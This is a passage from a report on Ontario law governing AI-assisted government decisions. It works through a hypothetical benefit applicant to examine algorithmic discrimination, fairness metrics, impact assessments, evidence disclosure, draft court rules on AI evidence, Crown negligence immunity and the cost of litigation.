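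Deleting place of origin from the data does not solve this, because other facts, called proxies, can stand in for it. The two commissions' assessment gives the examples of postal codes for race, gaps in work history for women, and competitive sports for men. Sometimes the protected ground is itself an input. The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (2025) describes a Dutch system, separate from SyRI, that gave extra scrutiny to people because of their ethnicity or dual nationality. The tax authority wrongly investigated 20,000 families for child benefit fraud and made about 10,000 of them repay tens of thousands of euros.

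Officials can pass on a system's bias or add their own. If Ruth's officer refuses nearly every high-risk file, almost any disparity in the scores becomes a disparity in refusals. If the officer overrides the label mainly for applicants who seem familiar, the refusals will be more unequal than the scores. In a submission on Bill 194, the Ontario Human Rights Commission cited its earlier finding that tools and standards in Ontario's child welfare system, combined with workers' biases, could lead to wrong assessments of the risk to children.

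### One system, two fairness measures

Developers also have to choose what counts as fair. Suppose the agency tests its score on 2,000 past applications and knows which applicants misreported their income.

| | Born abroad | Born in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misreported their income | 200 | 100 |
| Marked high risk | 200 | 100 |
| Marked high risk and had misreported | 120 | 60 |
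| Marked high risk but were honest | 80 | 40 |

One common measure, positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be right. The system passes on this measure because the share is 60 percent for both groups. It fails on another, the false positive rate, which is the share of honest people labelled high risk. That rate is 10 percent for applicants born abroad (80 out of 800) and 4.4 percent for those born in Canada (40 out of 900), so an honest applicant born abroad is more than twice as likely to get the label.

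The two results are linked by arithmetic:

false positive rate = (dishonest ÷ honest applicants) × (wrong ÷ right labels) × share of dishonest applicants caught

For applicants born abroad, this is 200/800 × 80/120 × 60 percent, or 10 percent. For the others, only the first fraction changes, to 100/900, which gives 4.4 percent. Whenever the groups misreport at different rates, an imperfect system that catches dishonest people equally well in both groups cannot pass both tests. The agency could set a higher threshold for immigrants to even out the false alarms, but it would then be treating people differently by origin and would need a legal justification, such as the Code's exception for programs that relieve disadvantage.

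Neither result settles a legal claim. The equal predictive values would help the agency show that the score is rationally connected to checking income, but the agency could not use them to rebut the complaint that honest immigrants bear more of the errors. The gap in false positives is good evidence of a disproportionate effect under both the Code and section 15. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

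Ruth would still have to connect that pattern to her own refusal. The explanation of her score helps, because it shows that without the 22 points for address changes she would have scored 60, below the threshold of 70. If she can show that address changes are a proxy for place of origin, and that the officer relied on the label, she has a strong case. The agency might reply that immigrants in the test did misreport more often. That reply is only as reliable as the records behind it, which may come from the kind of uneven checking described above.

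### What Canadian courts have decided

The leading Canadian case on bias in a government scoring tool is *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in federal prison, challenged psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to estimate the risk of reoffending. He argued that researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that the service had breached a statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, because it had known of these concerns for years and had not investigated them. The Court issued a declaration to that effect but rejected his Charter claims, including the one under section 15, for lack of evidence.

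Ewert's case is a useful guide to what Ruth would face, although the tools were not AI and prisons are outside the scope of *Accountable AI*. He won where the government had to show that it had checked its tools, but lost where he had to prove their effects. A general duty to test for bias would therefore help claimants a great deal, even if the Charter did not change.

In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), two Somali women challenged a tribunal's decision to take away their refugee status. Officials had persuaded the tribunal by comparing photographs, and would not disclose how they had made the match. The women suspected facial recognition and pointed to its higher error rates for darker-skinned women. The Federal Court set the decision aside on administrative law grounds, without having to decide whether the technology was discriminatory.

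### Why the LCO found the framework insufficient

The LCO finds that Ontario's human rights framework has many strengths but is "insufficient to protect human rights" when governments rely on AI for decisions. Its main concern is evidence, because Ruth sees only her own letter and score, while her claim depends on how the system treats thousands of other people.

Sometimes even the agency cannot easily produce the table above, because it never recorded applicants' place of origin. The two commissions say that ignorance is no defence, even if privacy law was the reason for it. That is right in principle, but it does not help a claimant who needs the missing figures to prove her case.

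The LCO also found no agreed answers on how to measure bias, what testing to require or what remedies to give. Recommendation 12 asks the province, the Ontario Human Rights Commission, technologists, human rights experts and community members to develop a human rights strategy for government AI. The strategy would cover:

- a human rights impact assessment designed for Ontario
- data standards, and guidelines or metrics for measuring bias
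- evidential standards for cases of systemic discrimination, meaning disadvantage that arises from how a system or institution works
- requirements for bias testing or auditing
- what counts as reasonable accommodation in an AI system
- whether the Code's remedies are sufficient
- access to justice

Human rights experts and affected communities would take part throughout a system's life. The LCO also describes guidance on which uses to prohibit as "a key element" of the strategy.

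The item on evidential standards could help Ruth the most. For example, once a claimant had identified a plausible proxy, a tribunal might presume that an untested system had a discriminatory effect and leave the agency to disprove it. The LCO does not propose this or any other specific rule. Accommodation also needs to be worked out. A person whose hospital stays make her income irregular might need an officer to assess her file without the score.

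The LCO does not name any use that governments should prohibit on human rights grounds. The hardest cases, such as predictive policing, fall under its separate criminal justice project, whose final report, *AI in Criminal Justice*, came out in October 2026.

### Whether AI entrenches or exposes discrimination

The LCO reports that some critics regard biased data as conclusive proof that governments should never use these tools to make decisions, and call the tools "a sophisticated form of racial profiling". Others value the tools because they can reveal systemic discrimination. The LCO does not choose between these views, but asks whether governments could use AI to find or address discrimination.

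AI can help reveal bias because an auditor can change Ruth's three addresses to one, run the model again and see exactly how her score changes. Nobody can run that test on a human officer, who may not know why she distrusted an applicant. But someone needs both access to the model and a motive to test it. An agency that keeps its model secret and collects no demographic data gets the risks of automation without this benefit. The critics are also right that testing won't solve the problem if the agency's only measure of honesty comes from years of biased investigations.

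### The Tribunal and the Commission

The Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario can compensate Ruth for her financial loss and for the injury to her dignity. It can also order the agency to do anything the Tribunal thinks would promote compliance with the Code. It might order the agency to stop counting address changes, retest the score by place of origin and reconsider past refusals. Such an order would go well beyond the usual result of judicial review.

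Such orders can be slow to work. In 1998, a board of inquiry, the Tribunal's predecessor, ordered Ontario's corrections ministry to deal with racism against Michael McKinnon, an Indigenous officer, and throughout its workplaces. In 2002, the board found that the ministry had not properly carried out the orders, and the litigation continued for years. An order to fix software would be easier to check than an order to change a workplace culture, provided that the person checking has the right skills.

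The Ontario Human Rights Commission can intervene in someone else's application or bring its own, but it does not decide cases. The LCO expects it to play an important role in test cases. It also writes policies, which the Tribunal must consider if a party asks. Its power to hold public inquiries and request documents may matter more for AI, because it could obtain the system-wide data that Ruth lacks. It has already examined AI in this way, in a chapter of its 2023 report on anti-Black racism in the Toronto police. Dino (2026), in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*, reported that the Commission is also concerned about private businesses using AI to set prices based on consumers' personal data.

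### The 2024 impact assessment

The LCO and the Commission released their impact assessment in November 2024, with contributions from the Canadian Human Rights Commission. It is the part of recommendation 12 that the LCO was able to deliver itself. It applies to "any algorithm", so it would cover simple arithmetic like Robodebt's, which Ontario's 2024 Act may not. An organization works through these steps:

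1. Describe the system's purpose, who could benefit or suffer harm, and what alternatives exist.
2. Decide whether the system is high risk, either because of how the organization will use it or because it may affect a historically disadvantaged group.
3. Test whether results differ by protected ground, look for proxies, and decide whether the law permits any difference.
4. Check whether the system accommodates people with disabilities and respects the interests of children.
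5. Place the system in one of six categories, from little concern to unjustified differential treatment.
6. Reduce the risks through internal review, disclosure, better data, consultation and regular testing.

The organization should do this when it first develops the idea, before release, within 90 days of a material change, and once a year. The advice for the worst category includes considering whether to abandon the system.

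The instructions for sorting systems into categories contain a serious mistake. One question is whether the system has a negative impact on people, and the next is whether there is a justifiable reason for the different treatment. A "yes" to either puts the system in the category for permitted exceptions, so a system that harms immigrants for no good reason would qualify. The worst category requires a "no" to both. The printed result for the justification question is also backwards, with unjustified different treatment labelled "likely not discrimination". The surrounding explanations make the intended meaning fairly clear, but an agency that only ticked the boxes could pass a discriminatory system.

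The assessment is voluntary and gives no legal protection to an organization that completes it. Lindsay and Thomas (2025) explain in *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment Backgrounder* that some businesses wanted a certificate they could rely on if someone challenged their system. Human rights experts opposed this because the law depends too much on the facts of each case and AI systems are too unpredictable. The commissions sided with the experts. They also limited the assessment to discrimination, leaving privacy and procedural fairness to other tools.

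The LCO does not think a voluntary assessment is enough. Lindsay and Thomas want legislation to require human rights assessments, with outside review of high-risk systems and public summaries for government systems. Some people they consulted warned that mandatory disclosure could discourage organizations from looking for problems. That worry is reasonable if assessments are voluntary, but much less so if the law requires both the assessment and its publication.

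Some organizations have used the tool voluntarily. For example, the University of Waterloo's *AI Human Rights Impact Assessment for Educators* (2025) adapts it for teaching. By April 2026, the Law Commission of Ontario was revising the assessment with the Commission in response to consultations and changes in the law, and called the update "forthcoming". In June, its website still listed the November 2024 edition.

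## Evidence, disclosure, cost and government liability

Ruth's arguments about fairness, reasonableness and discrimination all depend on facts about a scoring system that she does not control. To sue for damages, she would need even more technical evidence, because she would have to show that someone built or ran the system carelessly.

Suppose an update in May made the software count transfers between a person's own accounts as irregular bank deposits. Ruth moves money from savings to chequing every payday, and those transfers account for all 19 points that her deposits added to her score. Without the error she would have scored 63, below the threshold of 70.

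### Who holds the evidence

Ruth can prove her income with pay stubs and bank statements. To prove that the system erred, she needs much more.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's data and the breakdown of her score | The software counted her own transfers | The agency |
| Design documents | What the developers meant the deposit rule to count | The supplier, and perhaps the agency |
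| Version history | The rule changed shortly before she applied | The supplier or the agency, if either kept it |
| Test results | Whether anyone checked the update, and how many people it affected | The supplier or the agency, if either ran tests |
| An expert's opinion | Whether a careful developer would have caught the error | Nobody, until Ruth hires an expert |

An ordinary civil action gives the best access to these documents. Each side must produce every relevant document in its power, possession or control, according to *Summary of Proposed Changes to the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario*, and can question the other side under oath before trial. If only the supplier has the version history, Ruth must sue the supplier as well or ask the court to order the supplier to produce it. But if the refusal cost her $400 a month for a year, her claim is worth $4,800 and belongs in Small Claims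 Court, which hears claims of up to $50,000 and gives the parties no general right to discovery before trial.

On judicial review, the agency files the record of its decision, and Ruth has no general right to search its other files. The court accepts extra evidence only in limited situations, for example to show an unfair process that the record does not reveal. The Chinook applicants repeatedly ran into these limits. Tribunals, however, set their own disclosure rules. The Human Rights Tribunal expects parties to exchange arguably relevant documents and can order a party to produce them. Ruth might therefore learn more about the software from a discrimination claim than from judicial review.

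Disclosure in civil actions may soon become narrower. A separate working group is overhauling Ontario's civil rules, and its final policy report in December 2025 proposed that parties produce the documents they rely on and those they know the other side would need. This could hurt Ruth, because if nobody at the agency has noticed what the May update did, nobody there knows that the version history matters. She would then have to ask for a document she may not know exists. The overhaul may not get that far, though. Semple (2026), in *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario*, asked at the end of November whether it would achieve little.

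The Law Commission of Ontario warns that black box systems could create "burdensome and potentially impossible evidentiary thresholds" for plaintiffs. Ruth still has to show only that her account is more likely than not, but it may be impossible for her to get the evidence to do so. Robodebt's fault, by contrast, was simple enough to demonstrate with payslips. In *Snell v. Farrell* (1990), a case about eye surgery, the Supreme Court of Canada held that very little evidence of causation may be enough when the defendant has most of the facts and offers no evidence to the contrary. That would help Ruth link the faulty update to her refusal, but she would have to discover the update first.

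### Confidentiality and sealing orders

The agency or its supplier may object that the model is confidential. The LCO thinks the existing law on confidentiality and sealing orders, which keep court documents from the public, is probably sufficient. It thinks blanket sealing orders and the redaction of confidential information are likely to be problematic, and suggests that alternatives may be preferable.

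In *Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc* (2025), for example, a lawsuit by news publishers, OpenAI asked the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to seal parts of affidavits and transcripts about its corporate structure, web crawling and model training. OpenAI had to show that public access posed a serious risk to an important public interest, that no reasonable alternative would prevent the risk, and that the benefits of sealing outweighed the harm. Justice Kimmel granted the order. She acknowledged that the company's fear of what competitors would do was "inherently speculative", but nobody had contradicted the evidence for it or tested that evidence by cross-examination.

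The publishers' lawyers could still read the sealed passages under confidentiality restrictions, and Ruth's lawyer could ask for the same arrangement. A public agency would also find it harder to claim commercial harm, because it has no competitors, although its supplier does. The agency could argue more convincingly that publishing the model would help applicants game it.

The LCO is probably right that the law is adequate for Ruth's case, but sealing evidence could harm the next applicant's case more than hers. Ontario's rules generally prevent parties from using what they learn in discovery outside the case unless it becomes part of the court's public record. If a court sealed the details of the May update, someone else with the same faulty score would have to gather that evidence from scratch.

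### From monitoring to draft rules

In 2022, the LCO thought that the existing rules would probably let parties handle disputes about AI fairly, and it did not propose any specific rule of procedure or evidence. It recommended monitoring the Rules of Civil Procedure, with AI-specific rules to "be considered" as the law develops (Recommendation 15). It also recommended monitoring whether the law on expert evidence works in AI litigation (Recommendation 17).

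Three years later, the Civil Rules Committee, which makes the rules for Ontario's civil courts, decided to consider new ones. In July 2025 its subcommittee on AI, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal, asked for comments on four proposals:

- a definition of AI as technologies that "replicate human intelligence" in tasks such as learning and reasoning
- a duty on anyone who files AI-generated evidence to identify the software and the categories of data used to train it, and to show that the output is valid and reliable
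- a rule against deepfakes, under which a court would exclude evidence that is believable but could reasonably be fake, unless the party filing it shows that its value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect
- a test for AI output that takes the place of an expert's opinion, which would have to be relevant and necessary and rest on valid and reliable data and methods, properly applied to the case

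In its *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025), the Law Commission of Ontario supported all four proposals in principle but asked for changes. It noted that the name of a program and a broad category of data would not give an opponent enough to challenge a system. It wanted courts to be able to order more information, and disclosure to come early enough for the other side to find an expert. On deepfakes, it argued that weighing the evidence's value as proof against its prejudicial effect makes little sense when the question is whether the evidence is genuine, and it proposed a reliability test instead.

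The LCO also thought the definition was too narrow because it might exclude simpler tools such as risk assessments. It recommended the OECD's definition, which Ontario's 2024 Act largely follows. The OECD definition would probably cover Ruth's score but, like the Act's, it leaves out simple arithmetic.

The Toronto Lawyers' Association questioned whether Ontario needed new rules, arguing that courts could apply the existing rules, case law and evidence statutes to AI. Its president, Anna Wong, noted in Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* that people were doctoring photographs long before AI. The association did not oppose the proposals outright, but wanted to know why they were needed and how they would fit with the wider overhaul. Its position was close to the LCO's in 2022. The association's doubt is reasonable for deepfakes, since courts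 already require parties to authenticate evidence. It is weaker for disclosure, because a general duty to authenticate a document does not specify what a party must reveal about training data.

### The dispute over bias audits

The original proposals did not mention bias. Lindsay (2025), in *AI and Bias*, paraphrased the explanation Lauwers had given for the subcommittee at a town hall that October. The subcommittee preferred to leave the issue out until there was more research because, in its view, all AI contains some bias and experts do not agree on how to measure it.

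Lindsay replied that there is no agreed method for testing validity or reliability either, yet the draft required evidence of both. She also argued that human experts must swear to be impartial and face cross-examination, which an AI system cannot do. Her proposed wording would require a party filing AI evidence to "provide an audit for bias" if another party or the court suggested one was necessary. Expert evidence from AI would have to rest on representative data, and the audit's process and results would be available on request. The party would have to disclose any bias but not correct it, so that the judge could decide how much weight to give the evidence.

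Lindsay's argument about consistency is stronger. The lack of a single measure is a reason to let judges choose between measures, as they do with other disputed science. But her wording would let any opponent trigger an audit, which goes too far. A large company could demand one from a tenant who had used an AI tool to organize her evidence, even if bias had nothing to do with the case. It would be better to require an audit only when a party shows that bias could affect a point in dispute.

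The subcommittee has since moved towards the LCO's position. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported in November that the amended draft treats sampling bias and the kind of discrimination that the Human Rights Code prohibits as priority concerns. Under the draft, a court may require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that the system is valid and reliable. Lawyers would not automatically have to reveal their prompts, which may expose their strategy, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence if they withheld them. Courts would presume that undisclosed AI-generated material is inadmissible. Lauwers's summary, as reported, does not mention a mandatory bias audit.

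None of this was in force when Wilbur wrote. The committee had sent what Lauwers called a "seriously amended set of rules" to Attorney General Doug Downey, and Lauwers expected revised text that month. Ontario has already made a smaller change. A regulation filed in August 2026 requires parties and experts to certify that the quotations in their written arguments and reports are accurate, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)* (2026).

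### Whether the new rules would help Ruth

The draft rules cover AI evidence that a party files, whereas Ruth is challenging a decision that AI influenced. The rules would help her considerably if the agency defended a lawsuit by arguing that her score of 82 proves she probably misreported her income. The court could then make the agency identify the training data and show that the score is reliable.

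A sensible agency would instead file the officer's affidavit and Ruth's bank records, and say that the officer made up her own mind. The new duties would then probably not apply, because the agency would not be using AI output to prove anything. The score might still appear in the record on judicial review, but as part of the decision's history. The rules could even add to Ruth's costs if she used AI to analyze the agency's data. They would not bind the Human Rights Tribunal or the Federal Court, which have their own rules.

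A rule designed for Ruth's problem would apply whenever a public body used software to make or assist the decision in dispute. It could require the body to produce the score, the software version in use on the day of the decision, any impact assessment and the latest test results, whether or not it relied on them in court. The LCO's submission did not ask for this, although its concern for people challenging AI-based decisions would support such a rule.

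### Suing the province for negligence

If Ruth does find out about the May update, and the ministry responsible for the agency runs the software, she could sue the province for negligence. In recommendation 16, the LCO says the province should not be immune from such claims and should not use the Crown Liability and Proceedings Act, 2019 to bar claims over "developing, implementing, deploying and relying on AI systems".

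Section 11 of the Act prevents people from suing the province for negligence in a good-faith decision about a "policy matter". Courts had long protected core policy decisions, because voters rather than judges should decide how a government spends its money. They did not protect operational decisions, which put a policy into practice. But the Act's definition of a policy matter includes "the manner in which a program, project or other initiative is carried out", which seems to cover operational decisions too. *Law Commission of Ontario AI report demands government accountability*, a 2022 news report, described the Act as expanding immunity in this way.

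The Court of Appeal had already rejected that reading. *Francis v. Ontario* (2021) was a class action for prisoners whom Ontario had held in solitary confinement, including people with serious mental illness. The province argued that the Act barred their negligence claim. The court held that the Act preserved the distinction between policy decisions and operational ones, and it upheld an award of $30 million. The LCO published its recommendation 15 months later, so its concern was already partly out of date.

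Later decisions have drawn a similar line. In *Bowman v. Ontario* (2022), the court held that participants in a basic income pilot could not sue in negligence over its early cancellation because that was a policy choice, but it let their contract claim continue. In *Leroux v. Ontario* (2023), the court allowed a class action over long waits for disability services because the claim could be about how the province ran its waiting lists rather than how much it spent. *Leroux* is the closest of these cases to Ruth's, but it was a preliminary ruling that did not decide whether the province had been negligent.

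The Supreme Court gave further guidance in *Nelson v. Marchi* (2021), in which a woman hurt her leg crossing a snowbank that city workers had left beside parking spaces. To decide whether a choice is core policy, courts consider how senior the decision-maker was, how much deliberation took place, whether the choice involved setting budgets, and whether a court could judge it by objective standards. For Ruth's system, the results might look like this:

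| Decision | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The minister chooses to screen applications with software | Policy | A senior official allocates public money |
| The minister limits the benefit to people earning under $2,500 | Policy | The Act lists eligibility rules as policy matters |
| A manager sets the high-risk threshold at 70 | Uncertain | The manager may have weighed costs and errors, or just accepted the supplier's default |
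| The ministry decides not to have an audit program | Probably policy | The Act lists the existence of oversight mechanisms |
| Staff install the May update without the required tests | Operational | A court can compare their work with ordinary technical practice |
| Staff ignore complaints about miscounted transfers | Operational | Nobody made a policy choice to ignore them |

The fourth and fifth rows show a bad incentive. A ministry that adopts a testing policy and then neglects it could be easier to sue than one that never had a policy. Recommendation 16 does not solve this, because it proposes that the province not use the Act against AI claims but does not propose amending it. Mandatory testing would be a better solution, since a ministry could not easily describe ignoring a legal duty as a policy choice.

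The immunity does not cover bad faith, which would matter if officials knew the software was wrong and kept using it. Section 17 of the Act required plaintiffs to get the court's permission before suing the province for bad faith or for misfeasance in public office, a deliberate abuse of power. To get permission, they had to file evidence without any discovery from the province. In *Poorkid Investments v. Ontario* (2023), brought by businesses and property owners over the policing of blockades near Caledonia, the Court of Appeal struck down the permission requirement because it obstructed access to the courts. This is probably the most useful of these rulings for AI cases, since the evidence of what officials knew about a faulty system would be in their emails.

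Ruth would still have to show that the ministry owed her a duty of care. Courts are cautious about finding one when a public program causes only financial loss, particularly if the person could have sought judicial review instead, and the 2024 Act does not create one. If the supplier made the mistake, she would have to sue the supplier or prove that the ministry's own staff were careless, because the province is generally not liable for the torts of independent contractors. An untested software update is an ordinary kind of carelessness, and Ruth's main difficulty is that she lacks the documents to prove it. *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* examines a different difficulty, that of applying tort law to machines that act autonomously.

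### Who can afford to sue

The LCO worries that people without money or expert help will have no realistic way to challenge government decisions that rely on AI. If an expert charges $350 an hour and needs 60 hours to examine the scoring system, Ruth will pay $21,000 to pursue a claim worth $4,800. If she loses in the ordinary civil courts, she may also have to pay part of the province's legal costs.

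The draft evidence rules could make this worse. The Ontario Bar Association's *Rules of Civil Procedure Relating to Evidence and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that most witnesses could not explain why software is valid and reliable, so parties would have to hire experts. It suggested that courts approve some programs in advance, or accept reusable certificates from experts confirming that a program works when used properly. This would save money, but a certificate would not reveal an error introduced after it was issued, and Ruth would still need an expert to dispute the certificate. The LCO asked for a rule requiring judges to consider the effect on access to justice when they apply the new provisions. Such a rule might lead a judge to give Ruth more time or order more disclosure, but it would not cover her expert's fees.

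A class action would let claimants share the cost of an expert. If the May update affected 2,000 people who each lost $4,800, their claims would total $9.6 million and the same expert would cost each of them $10.50. They would also get full discovery, which Small Claims Court does not offer. Ontario has a public fund that can cover a class's expenses and protect it from an order to pay the other side's costs. However, since 2020 a class has had to show that its common questions predominate over individual ones. That should be possible if one update wrongly raised everyone's score, but much harder if each officer used the score differently.

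These cases suggest that the LCO's warning is right about individuals but too broad as a prediction about litigation. The prisoners in *Francis* and the families in *Leroux* were not well-resourced. Civil society groups brought the SyRI case, and a public legal aid body represented Deanna Amato in her Robodebt case. People with little money can sue if a lawyer or an organization takes up their case. But such backers look for cases that affect many people, and an applicant with only a two-line letter cannot tell them whether hers does.

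Some claims have cheaper routes. The Human Rights Tribunal does not normally order the losing side to pay costs, and a publicly funded centre offers applicants free legal help. Community legal clinics help people with benefit disputes. Publishing test results would probably help in all these cases more than any of the draft court rules, because a clinic could then spot a pattern without paying for its own investigation.

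### Training and monitoring

Recommendation 18 asks the government, judges, court administrators and legal organizations to develop training on AI for judges, tribunal members, lawyers and court staff. Some of this has begun. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reported in October on an updated document to help federally appointed judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes. *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (Law Times, 2026) reported in June that courts were developing policies and guidelines for good AI practice. Judges also need to know how to read an error rate or decide whether a request for test data is reasonable, which guidance on spotting fake videos will not teach them.

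Recommendation 19 asks the same kinds of organizations, along with academics and NGOs, to consider a working group to monitor and report on AI in the civil and administrative justice systems. The Civil Rules Committee's AI subcommittee does part of this job. Ontario Courts' *Civil Rules Committee* lists it as a standing subcommittee, so it can keep studying the issue after the first rules are finished. But its work concerns court rules, and most people who dispute a benefit decision will never reach a court that uses those rules.
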